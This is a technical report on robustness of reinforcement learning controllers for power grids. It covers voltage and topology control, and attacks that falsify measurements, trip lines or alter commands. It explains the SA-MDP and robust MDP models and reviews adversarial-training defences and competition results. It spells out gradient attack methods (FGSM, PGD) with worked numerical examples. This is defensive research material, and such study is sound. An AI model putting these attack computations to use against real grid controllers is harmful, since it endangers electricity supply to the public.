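# Adversarial training and robust-MDP defences for reinforcement learning controllers of power grids

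## Learned grid controllers, attacks on them and the measures of harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and learns to favour those that score well. Power engineers have applied it to jobs that human operators and fixed automatic rules do today, such as holding voltages within limits on a local network or steering power away from an overloaded transmission line. The learned decision rule, or policy, is usually a neural network, and a small, deliberately chosen change in a neural network's input can produce a very different output. An attacker who tampers with voltage readings might therefore get a controller to push a healthy network out of its limits, and one who trips a power line might put the controller in a situation it never met in training. Adversarial training and the related robust decision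 models are meant to remove these weaknesses before a controller goes into service. Some researchers also use reinforcement learning to respond to a cyberattack on other equipment, for instance by readjusting devices the attacker has not reached, but this report is about defending the learned controllers themselves.

### A voltage controller as a Markov decision process

A distribution feeder carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Voltage drops along the way, and solar panels can push it up again. The American standard allows a deviation of 5% in either direction, or 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (p.u.), where 1 p.u. is the nominal voltage. Volt-VAR control keeps every connection point, or bus, inside that band. It uses regulators, which are transformers that adjust their output voltage in small steps called taps, and often batteries. It also uses capacitors and solar inverters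 to supply reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without doing useful work.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) built a learned controller for the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network. They described its task as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a decision that repeats step after step. Each step is one hour, and an episode is 24 steps, or one day.

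The state $s$ contains the voltage at each bus, the charge of each battery and the latest settings of the other devices. The action $a$ is a new setting for every device: one of 33 tap positions for a regulator, on or off for a capacitor, and an output level for each inverter and battery. The transition probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. On a feeder, the power-flow equations determine the voltages once the loads, the sunshine and the device settings are fixed, so the only randomness comes from the loads and the solar output.

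The reward $r$ is the score for one step. Chung and Zhang took theirs from Fan, Lee and Wang (2021), in *PowerGym*, where it is the negative of three penalties:

$$r = -f_{\text{volt}} - f_{\text{ctrl}} - f_{\text{power}}$$

The voltage penalty $f_{\text{volt}}$ sums how far the voltage at each bus lies outside the band, in p.u. The control penalty $f_{\text{ctrl}}$ accounts for wear by adding 1/33 for each tap step and each capacitor switching, and a further amount for discharging a battery. On the 123-bus feeder, the power penalty $f_{\text{power}}$ is ten times the fraction of power lost in the network.

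Training looks for a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, that earns the most reward over the whole day and not just in the next hour. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward a policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

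The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. At 0.95, which Fan and colleagues suggest, the last hour of the day weighs about 31% as much as the first. At Chung and Zhang's 0.995, it weighs about 89% as much.

The related Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward when the controller takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Chung and Zhang's controller uses a network to estimate the Q-values of the available actions and takes the action with the highest estimate. An attacker can use the same estimates to find the action with the lowest.

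### Topology control, frequency control and the simulators

On the high-voltage transmission network, the usual danger is an overloaded line. Every line has a thermal limit, a current above which it overheats, and topology control relieves a line near its limit by changing how the network is connected. A substation typically has two internal busbars, and each generator, load or line end there can connect to either. Moving some of them to the second busbar splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts up to $2^N$ such arrangements for a substation with $N$ elements, or up to 1,024 for ten elements. These actions are attractive largely because they have no operating cost, but people find their effects hard to predict. The controller can also switch whole lines or change the output of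 power plants. It uses a lot of data. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a test environment with 4,295 features in each observation.

Frequency control balances generation against demand from second to second. When demand exceeds generation, the rotating machines on the grid slow down and the frequency falls below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz; a surplus of generation raises it. A learned frequency controller reads the deviation and adjusts the output of generators or batteries, and its reward typically falls in proportion to the remaining deviation. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) examines a controller that handles both frequency and voltage on a microgrid, a small grid able to run on its own.

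Much of the evidence on voltage and topology control comes from two open-source simulators. PowerGym, by Fan and colleagues, covers Volt-VAR control on four feeders that range from 13 buses to 8,500 nodes. Loads follow stored daily profiles, and OpenDSS, a standard engineering program, solves the power flow. A PowerGym episode always runs to its end, however bad the voltages get, so blackouts can't be used as a measure of harm. Fan and colleagues rank the 123-bus feeder as the least prone of the four to voltage violations when loads are at their normal level, so a result of zero violations on it may partly reflect the feeder rather than the controller.

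Grid2Op, designed by the French transmission operator RTE, simulates transmission networks. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), it has mainly been used for the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions. It advances in five-minute steps and can take lines out of service for planned maintenance, at random, or through a programmed opponent. Its documentation describes it as a research testbed that nobody has tried in production. It is not designed to simulate fast automatic controls, so studies of frequency control need other models.

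### Three places to attack

An adversary can interfere with the measurements, with the grid or with the commands.

In an observation attack, the adversary falsifies measurements on their way to the controller without altering the grid itself. Suppose the voltage at a bus is 1.00 p.u. but the controller receives a reading of 0.93. It raises the regulator by ten taps of 0.00625 p.u. each, expecting to bring the voltage back to about 0.99, and the true voltage climbs to 1.06. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) notes that a falsified observation affects what happens next only if it changes the controller's decision. Several defences therefore try to keep the decision the same when observations are falsified. The state-adversarial Markov decision process is the formal model of observation attacks.

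An attack on the grid itself changes the physical system but leaves the measurements accurate. For example, the adversary trips a line, and the controller correctly reads that the line is out. The controller may still have no good action left because it needed to prepare earlier. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, designed an opponent of this kind for Grid2Op. A steady output is undesirable under such an attack, since the controller has to respond well to the outage. A defence that works against false readings may therefore not help against line outages.

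The adversary can also alter commands, so that when the policy orders a capacitor off, the device receives an order to stay on. Schott and colleagues group this with changes to the grid because in both cases an action no longer has its usual effect. The distinction still matters to engineers, because the attacker needs access to a different communication channel. The microgrid study mentioned above simulated attacks on both the channel that carries measurements to the controller and the one that carries commands from it.

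*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two targets, the reward and the policy itself. The controller uses rewards only while it is learning, so protecting them means securing the training process. The defences discussed here protect a trained controller during operation.

### How an attacker computes a false measurement

Without some limit, an observation attacker could feed the controller anything at all. The customary limit is a perturbation bound $\delta$, the most by which the attacker may change any one measurement. If $\eta$ is the list of changes, the controller receives $s+\eta$, subject to

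$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \delta$$

where the symbol on the left stands for the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The bound holds for each measurement separately. The attacker does not have to divide a budget among them and may shift every reading by the full $\delta$ at once.

Chung and Zhang set $\delta$ to 0.1 and let the attacker change only voltage magnitudes. In per-unit terms, this large allowance is as wide as the entire permitted band, so the attacker can make a bus at the lower limit appear to be at the upper limit. Results for different values of $\delta$ are not comparable without converting $\delta$ to physical terms in this way.

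Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the policy's parameters and can compute exactly how its output responds to each input. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and must fall back on random changes, or on what it can infer by watching the controller work. White-box access is a pessimistic assumption about a utility's control room, but testers make it on purpose. The best attack with full knowledge does at least as much harm as the best attack with less. (Whether a particular white-box method finds the best attack is another matter.)

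The two standard white-box methods both use the gradient, which gives, for each measurement, how steeply some quantity changes when that measurement rises slightly. The quantity here is a score $J$ that grows as the controller's choice gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$\eta_{\text{FGSM}} = \delta\cdot\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s J(s)\bigr)$$

Only the sign of the gradient matters, so every measurement with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\delta$, up if that raises $J$ and down otherwise.

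Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$s^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\delta\Bigl(s^{(k)} + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s J(s^{(k)})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The projection $\Pi_\delta$ moves any reading that is more than $\delta$ from its true value back to the edge of the allowed range.

For example, if two buses read 1.00 and 1.03 p.u., $\delta = 0.1$ and the gradient of $J$ is $(4.0, -0.5)$, FGSM changes the readings to 1.10 and 0.93 in one step. PGD with $\alpha = 0.0125$ first moves them to 1.0125 and 1.0175. If the gradient at this new point is $(3.6, 0.2)$, the second step moves them to 1.025 and 1.03. The second reading returns to its starting value because lowering it helped the attacker only over a short distance. FGSM lowered it to 0.93 because it used only the gradient at the starting point. If the first reading keeps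 moving in the same direction, it reaches 1.10 after eight steps and the projection holds it there.

These values of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ come from Chung and Zhang, who run the attack for 20 steps from a random starting point inside the bound. The steps can cover a total of 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25, which is more than the range's width of 0.2, so the attack can reach either edge from any starting point.

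Their score $J$ compares the policy with a hypothetical bad policy that favours the action with the lowest Q-value. They describe $J$ as the discrepancy between the two, but an attacker would want to shrink that discrepancy, and the formulas above increase $J$. The formulas make sense if $J$ has the opposite sign, so that it grows as the controller approaches the bad policy.

### Measures of harm

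The basic measure for voltage control is the average number of voltage violations per time step, where each bus outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. counts as one violation. Totals are harder to read because they depend on the length of the test. For example, 600 violations over fifty simulated days of 24 steps, or 1,200 steps, means one bus out of limits every two hours on average. A count also ignores how large each violation is, so a bus at 1.051 p.u. counts as much as one at 1.15 p.u.

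For topology control, the starting point is the loading of each line, which is its current divided by its thermal limit. A value above 1 is an overload. By default, according to Grid2Op's *Parameters* page, the simulator disconnects a line after it has been above its limit for two steps, or at once if the current passes a higher threshold, which is twice the limit in the page's example. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which describes one of the L2RPN competitions, gives 15 minutes as an example of how long an overload may be tolerated. When a line is disconnected, its power flows through neighbouring lines and may overload them.

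The simulator declares a blackout and stops if even a single load or generator loses its connection, if the network splits into separate pieces, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. The other common measure, besides reward, is therefore the number of steps survived. At five minutes a step, a full week is 2,016 steps. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) is among the works that report both measures. Steps survived doesn't distinguish a week with lines running just under their limits from one with lines well below them, but it does record blackouts, the event that operators most want to avoid.

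The measure of harm for frequency control is the frequency deviation, the difference in hertz between the actual and nominal frequency. The largest deviation after a disturbance and the recovery time are both useful, because protective equipment disconnects customers or generators once the frequency deviates too far.

Many studies lead with the fall in reward under attack. This measure is convenient but often misleading, because the reward adds together things of very different importance, using weights chosen to make training work. With the PowerGym weights, one tap step carries about the same penalty as 30 buses each lying 0.001 p.u. outside the band. Suppose two hypothetical attacks target a feeder that would otherwise have had no violations or tap movements in that hour, and that power losses stay the same. Attack A makes several regulators move in opposite directions, so their effects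 mostly cancel. Attack B raises one regulator near the substation by two taps, which lifts 40 buses from 1.0405 to 1.053 p.u.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Tap steps moved | 20 | 2 |
| Reward lost to tap movement | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Buses outside the band | 2 | 40 |
| Distance outside, per bus | 0.02 p.u. | 0.003 p.u. |
| Reward lost to voltage | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Total fall in reward | 0.65 | 0.18 |

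Attack A is more than three times as harmful as attack B when measured by reward, but attack B is twenty times worse when measured by violations. These numbers are invented, but Chung and Zhang saw a similar reversal in simulation, where FGSM lowered the reward more than PGD did but PGD caused more violations. Counting violations is also an incomplete measure of harm, since an engineer might well worry more about two buses at 1.07 than about forty at 1.053. Still, the number and depth of violations refer to something physical, unlike a fall in reward of 0.65.

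Competition scores have the same defect, because an average doesn't show how many scenarios the controller completed. Omnes and colleagues describe the L2RPN scale as running from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100 for completing the scenario and running the grid cheaply. On this scale, a controller that does nothing scores 0 and one that completes the scenario scores 80. An average of 60 over four scenarios could mean that the controller completed three and scored the same as doing nothing in the fourth, or that all four ended early.

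### Nominal performance

Nominal performance is how well the controller does when nobody attacks it. A real controller would spend nearly all its time in that condition, so a defence that makes it slightly worse every hour may not be worth using even if it works. The loss is the difference in nominal performance between the undefended and defended controllers on the same test days.

Reward is a more reasonable measure without an attack than under one, because the controller was trained to maximise it in roughly these conditions, though the problem with its weights remains. It should be reported alongside two physical measures, power loss and the number of device switchings. Power loss is the share of energy that the network dissipates before it reaches customers, and it has a direct financial cost. The number of device switchings (tap movements and capacitor operations, usually per time step)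 indicates wear, since regulators and capacitor banks are mechanical equipment that can perform only a limited number of operations. For topology control, the corresponding measures are operating cost and the number of steps survived with no opponent present.

The number of switchings also matters under attack. A defended controller can keep every voltage inside the band by switching its regulators much more often than before, and a table that lists only violations would make this look like a complete success.

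## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the controller always sees the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) dropped only that assumption in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP, or ASMDP in some grid papers) adds an adversary who shows the controller a false state in place of the true one.

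At each step the grid is in some state $s$. The adversary picks a false state $\hat s = \nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted falsifications. The controller receives $\hat s$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$. The grid then moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$, and the controller receives the reward $r(s,a,s')$. The probability and the reward both depend on the true state $s$. In the earlier example of a falsified voltage, the true 1.00 p.u. belongs to $s$ and the reported 0.93 p.u. to $\hat s$.

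With the perturbation bound from the previous section, $B(s)$ contains every state whose measurements all lie within $\delta$ of the true ones. Chung and Zhang instead restrict $B(s)$ to states with the true battery charges and device settings. A utility that throws out physically inconsistent sets of readings could shrink $B(s)$ further.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and that the rule behind it never changes. Attacks such as FGSM roughly fit this description, since the same state and the same trained network produce the same false reading. (PGD from a random starting point does not quite fit, but the analysis also covers adversaries who randomise.)

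### The Bellman equation under the worst adversary

For a fixed policy, let $\tilde V^\pi(s)$ be the discounted reward it can expect from the true state $s$ if the adversary does as much harm as possible from then on. It satisfies

$$\tilde V^\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation in three places. The minimum means that the adversary considers every permitted false state and uses the most harmful. The false state $\hat s$ appears only in the policy because it affects only the controller's choice; the transition probability and the reward still depend on the true state $s$. The future value is $\tilde V^\pi(s')$, the value under continued attack, so the adversary plans ahead. For example, it might get the controller to empty its batteries at noon,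 which does no visible damage then but leaves nothing for the evening peak. If $B(s)$ contains only $s$, the equation becomes the ordinary one.

The Q-value attacks in the previous section also account for future rewards, but a Q-value learned without an adversary estimates the return when no later step is attacked. An attack that uses such Q-values may miss the worst case, so the reward a controller earns against it is an optimistic estimate of $\tilde V^\pi$.

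The equation can be solved by starting from any guess and repeatedly computing the right-hand side for every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the error shrinks by at least 5% a round when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 0.5% when it is 0.995. In the proof, which is in the paper's appendix, they treat the adversary's problem as an ordinary Markov decision process in which the action is the false state to show and the reward is the controller's with its sign reversed. It follows that a single adversary, which need not randomise, is worst from every starting state, and that an attacker can be trained by reinforcement learning. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), uses this to train a controller and an adversary in alternation.

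The equation can't be solved exactly for a real feeder, because the procedure goes through every state and every false state in $B(s)$, and voltages are continuous. Researchers instead attack the controller and measure the effect.

### A two-state voltage example

The equation evaluates a given policy. Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example shows. Suppose the voltage at a bus is either low or high, and the controller has one step in which to raise or lower it. The controller earns 1 for raising a low voltage or lowering a high one, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may show the controller either state as the other.

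| Policy | Low, no attack | High, no attack | Low, attacked | High, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always raise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always lower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that acts on the reading always chooses correctly without an attack, but always wrongly under one, because the adversary swaps the readings. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 in both states, and no deterministic policy earns at least 0.5 in both under attack. (The only deterministic policy missing from the table does the opposite of what the reading suggests, and the adversary defeats it by reporting the truth.) This can't happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, where for every randomised policy some deterministic one does at least as well in every state.

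No policy is best in both states either. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a policy raises the voltage when the reading is low, and $p_H$ the same probability when the reading is high. If the voltage is truly low, the adversary shows whichever reading makes raising less likely, and the policy earns $\min(p_L,p_H)$. If it is truly high, the policy earns $1-\max(p_L,p_H)$. The two rewards add up to

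$$1-|p_L-p_H|$$

which is never more than 1. A policy that was best in both states would have to match "always raise" in the low state and "always lower" in the high state, for a total of 2. The formula also shows that any difference in how the policy treats the two readings lowers the total.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same two results with a three-state example that has no final step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a controller that chooses correctly at every step earns 100. An adversary that can show any state as any other reduces the best ordinary policy's score from 100 to 0 in all three states. Choosing each action by coin toss earns 50 from every state. Always taking the first action earns 0 from the first state and 100 from the other two. A memoryless policy can match those two scores of 100 only by taking the first action whatever the reading, so it earns 0 from the first state, where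 a coin toss would earn 50.

The outcome in the two-state example is so bad because the false readings span the whole gap between two states that need opposite actions. Suppose the low voltage is 0.94 p.u. and the high one 1.06. With $\delta = 0.05$, a low bus can show at most 0.99 and a high one at least 1.01, so a policy that raises the voltage whenever the reading is below 1.00 earns 1 in both states under any attack. With $\delta = 0.1$, the adversary can report 1.00 in both states, and the impossibility returns.

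### When an optimal robust policy exists

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of an optimal policy, one that is best in every state, probably doesn't suit the SA-MDP. They left open whether a policy with memory could meet that definition. They also showed that the loss under attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within $B(s)$. This bound is the basis of the policy regulariser discussed later.

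A policy cannot, in general, be best in every state, however much it remembers. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) returns to the three-state example. To earn anything from the first state, a policy must at some point take the second action after a run of reports that all name the first state. But the adversary can send the same reports when the grid is in the third state, where the first action would have earned the full reward every time. Any policy that gains reward in the first state therefore loses some in the third. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that a policy that is best in every state may also not exist when several controllers act together, as they do in distributed schemes for power grids.

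Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that an optimal robust policy does exist if one specifies how likely each starting state is and allows the policy to use memory. In the two-state example, if the voltage is low 70% of the time, "always raise" earns 0.7 on average under attack, and no policy does better. Training already averages over a set of simulated days, so it has a well-defined target. But the mix of days matters more than usual, because two controllers trained on different mixes may each be right for their own mix and still fail in different states.

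Memory can help a controller, for example by revealing that a voltage reading jumped when no device or load had changed. Schott and colleagues report that networks that take a sequence of observations as input are less sensitive to a false reading at a single moment. But an attacker can use memory too, so giving it to both sides can lower or raise the controller's reward. In a two-step game built by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the reward fell from 0.25 when neither side had memory to 0 when both did. On a 12-step version of the video game Freeway, it rose from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 when there was no adversary. The time their method takes to solve randomly generated games rose from about 52 seconds at eight steps to 2,200 seconds at ten, and a day of Volt-VAR control has 24 steps and far more possible actions.

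Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, are much more optimistic. They restrict the adversary to false states that call for the same action as the true one:

$$B^*(s) = \bigl\{\hat s\in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\bigr\}$$

Here $Q^*$ gives the Q-values of the ordinary optimal policy, and $\arg\max_a$ gives the best action. Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy, which is deterministic, is also the best policy in every state under attack. Every reading the adversary can show has the same best action, so false readings do not change what the policy does. The policy is therefore robust without losing nominal performance.

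Whether this applies to a grid depends on how often a false reading would change the best action. Li and colleagues argue that such changes are rare. They show that these changes occur only within the perturbation bound of either a tie between two best actions or a certain kind of jump in $Q^*$. They put the volume of this region at roughly $\delta^d$, where $d$ is the number of measurements, which is tiny when $d$ is large.

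That estimate looks wrong for voltage control. If $Q^*$ is continuous and the best action changes from "raise" to "hold" as a voltage rises, the two actions must have equal value somewhere in between. With many measurements, the states where this happens normally form a surface rather than isolated points, and the layer within $\delta$ of a surface has a volume proportional to $\delta$, not $\delta^d$. Suppose a bus voltage is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.90 to 1.10 p.u., and the best action changes at 0.95 and at 1.05. With $\delta = 0.005$, the attacker can push the reading across a threshold in 10% of cases. With 20 such buses that vary independently, each with its own device, the attacker can do this to at least one bus in about 88% of states. With $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker can do it in every state, even with a single bus. Real voltages move together and mostly stay inside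 the band, so these percentages are only illustrative, but the exceptions here become more common as measurements are added.

Experiments on four Atari games do support Li and colleagues. Their defended controller earned about the same reward with and without a 10-step PGD attack. But a slightly altered video frame still shows the same game, while a voltage reading that is off by 0.1 p.u. may call for a different action.

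Li and colleagues' explanation of why trained networks are fragile is more useful for grids. Ordinary Q-learning reduces the average error in its Q-values, but narrow spikes of error can remain even when the average is small, and an attacker needs only one within reach. Li and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a Q-function with an arbitrarily small average error can still have a harmful spike within reach of almost every state. If the largest error (the "infinity measurement error" of the title) is small instead, only the states near a genuine tie between actions remain exposed. Their training method therefore minimises an approximation of the largest error.

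### Robust MDPs, games and partial observability

Three other models look similar to the SA-MDP and describe different problems.

In a robust MDP the controller sees the true state, but nobody knows exactly how the grid will respond to its actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P)$$

where $P$ is a complete table of transition probabilities, $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ contains every table that is plausible given the data. For instance, $\mathcal P$ might contain all tables whose entries lie within a certain distance of historical estimates. One can think of this as a game in which "Nature" picks the worst table once, before the first step, and then has to keep to it.

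If Nature may choose the response in each state separately (s-rectangularity) and the set is convex and compact (closed and bounded), then some memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Otherwise such a policy may not exist, and even computing the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

For a fixed policy, an SA-MDP looks like a rectangular robust MDP, because in each state the adversary selects among several distributions over the next state, one for each reading it could show. But the policy determines those distributions. The adversary has only one option if the policy ignores its readings, and many if the policy reacts sharply to small changes in them. Changing the policy's response to one reading also changes what the adversary can do in every true state where it could show that reading. In the two-state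 example, this coupling rules out a policy that is best in both states.

In a zero-sum game, or Markov game, the opponent acts directly on the grid by making a move $o$, and the next state depends on both players' moves through $T(s'\mid s,a,o)$. Both players see the true state. Unlike Nature in the basic robust MDP, the opponent can make a new move at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that Q-learning still converges in this setting when extended to learn a Q-value for each pair of moves. Omnes and colleagues' line-tripping opponent in Grid2Op is of this type.

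The last model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller receives an observation $x$ with a fixed probability $O(x\mid s)$. If a sensor in the two-state example reports the wrong state 10% of the time, acting on the reading earns 0.9 on average in both states. A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time is just as useful, since the controller can do the opposite of what the reading suggests. A controller can learn a fixed error rate and correct for it, but an adversary chooses its false readings based on the controller's policy, so its error rate isn't fixed.

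Kaplowitz and colleagues convert any SA-MDP into a partially observable two-player game in which only the adversary sees the state. They split each step in two, so that the adversary first chooses the reading the controller receives and the controller then acts. The discount factor becomes $\sqrt\gamma$ because there are now twice as many steps.

### A false reading, a tripped line and a wrong impedance

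Three faults that a grid controller might face show where each model applies.

| | What the controller sees | What is wrong | Who chooses it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified voltage reading | A false voltage | Only the reading | An attacker, at every step | SA-MDP |
| Tripped line | The outage, correctly | The grid has lost a line | An attacker, at a chosen moment | Zero-sum game |
| Wrong line impedance | True voltages | The simulator used in training | Nobody; the value is fixed | Robust MDP |

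Zhang and colleagues designed the SA-MDP for cases like the falsified reading. A robust MDP would not capture the problem, because its controller would receive the true voltage of 1.00 p.u. and would not change the taps. A POMDP with ordinary sensor noise would understate the problem, because independent errors at many buses partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can shift all the readings in the most harmful direction.

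The SA-MDP can't represent the tripped line, because $B(s)$ changes only the controller's observations and the line itself would stay in service. The game represents the trip directly. If storms rather than attackers trip the line, and engineers don't know how often, a robust MDP with an uncertain outage probability is the better model. An attacker might also trip a line and report it as closed. Modelling this attack requires combining the game with the SA-MDP, and a controller trained for only one of them would be unprepared for the other part of the attack.

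The wrong impedance is the least obvious case. Suppose a line's reactance (the part of its impedance that links reactive power to voltage) is 0.04 p.u. in the simulator but 0.05 in reality. To support a neighbouring bus, the controller injects 0.4 p.u. of reactive power at a bus with a measured voltage of 1.032 p.u. In the simulator, the voltage there rises by about 0.016 to 1.048. On the real feeder, it rises by about 0.020 to 1.052, which violates the voltage limit. Every measurement was accurate and there was no attack, but the transition differed from the one the controller learned.

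This uncertainty isn't rectangular, because the line has the same reactance at midnight as at noon. A rectangular set would let the reactance be 0.05 under heavy load and 0.03 under light load, which makes the problem easier to solve but is more pessimistic than reality. A controller with memory can also learn about a fixed unknown value. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two possible sets of transition probabilities, in which the best memoryless policy picks the right action half the time. A policy that uses the result of its first action can identify the true set and choose correctly from then on. At $\gamma = 0.95$, his formulas give a worst-case reward of about 4.9 without memory and 9.3 with it. A voltage controller could similarly infer the reactance by comparing the effects of its first few adjustments with the predicted effects.

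An impedance error can also affect the readings if a utility calculates the voltages at unmetered buses from a network model, because wrong impedances in the model produce wrong voltages. Zhang and colleagues count state-estimation errors among the disturbances that an SA-MDP can describe, so a controller on such a feeder would face uncertain transitions and false observations at the same time.

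## Adversarial training against line outages and other changes to the grid

Grid operators already prepare for lost equipment by following the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep operating normally after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power plant. They check this by forecasting the next few hours and simulating the loss of each element in turn. According to Omnes and colleagues, who work for RTE, operators are moving from refreshing this check every three hours to every 15 minutes, and they don't have the computing time to simulate every outage that often.

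Omnes and colleagues therefore proposed training the controller against an opponent that trips lines, so that the finished controller should cope with outages without simulating them first. It can keep the grid in a state where no single outage overloads anything (prevention), or it can respond after an outage but before the overloads disconnect more lines (correction). The controller sees every outage correctly, so the problem is a zero-sum game rather than an SA-MDP.

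### The max-min objective and the fixed adversary

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the controller, $\theta'$ those of the adversary, and $J(\theta,\theta')$ the total reward the controller can expect over an episode when both of them act. Adversarial training aims for

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\theta'}\,J(\theta,\theta')$$

The minimum is a given controller's reward under the adversary that harms it most. The maximum selects the controller with the highest worst-case reward.

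Reinforcement learning can train an adversary to trip lines against a fixed controller, just as it can train one to falsify measurements. The adversary needs limits on which lines it can trip and how often, because no controller could keep the grid running if a line were lost at every step.

The direct way to solve the whole problem, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains the two sides in turn. A hypothetical grid with two vulnerable lines shows how this can go wrong. The controller has three ways of preparing, with these rewards:

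| | Line A trips | Line B trips |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for A | 90 | 20 |
| Prepare for B | 30 | 90 |
| Prepare partly for both | 70 | 70 |

The max-min choice is to prepare partly for both, which guarantees 70. But if the controller starts by preparing for A, the adversary learns to trip B, the controller switches to preparing for B, the adversary goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. Preparing for both is never the best reply to an adversary that always trips the same line, though it is the best reply to one that trips each line half the time, since the other two choices then earn only 55 and 60. Real training changes both sides gradually, which softens the effect. Still, Pan, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, cite earlier evidence that training the two sides in turn converges slowly and adds no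 robustness.

They used a cheaper version with a fixed adversary:

1. Train a controller in the ordinary way.
2. Train an adversary against a controller of this kind, then freeze its parameters.
3. Run episodes in which the adversary observes the grid and may trip a line, the grid changes, and the controller observes the result and acts. Record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Adjust the controller's parameters in the direction that increases its reward, and return to step 3.

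Step 4 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Adversarial training here fine-tunes a controller that has already been trained. When Pan and colleagues started step 3 from random parameters instead, they found it difficult to train the controller at all.

In the table above, a controller trained against a frozen adversary that always trips A learns to prepare for A. It earns 90 in training but only 20 against an attacker who trips B. The reward under a fixed adversary is therefore an optimistic measure of robustness.

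### Random outages in the L2RPN competitions

Omnes and colleagues also used a fixed opponent, but they wrote its rule by hand. It disconnects one line for four hours, once in every 24 hours, at a random time. It can choose among 10 lines on a grid that represents about a third of the IEEE 118-bus network. All 10 also undergo planned maintenance, so the controllers had already faced outages on these lines.

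The opponent chooses a line with probability proportional to the line's present loading divided by its own average loading. For example, a line at 90% of its limit that averages 60% gets a weight of 1.5, while a line at 50% that averages 25% gets 2.0. The opponent is more likely to choose the second line, although it is further from its limit. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but also spread over all ten lines, partly so that contestants couldn't predict them. They decided against a trained opponent because it would have needed a range of reliable controllers to practise on.

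Two L2RPN competitions from 2020 allow a rough comparison, because the one at NeurIPS used this opponent and the one at the WCCI conference had none. Omnes and colleagues ran four leading agents (trained controllers) in both settings, along with reco_powerline, a baseline that only reconnects lines.

| Agent | Competition it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
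| rl_agnet | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| reco_powerline | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |

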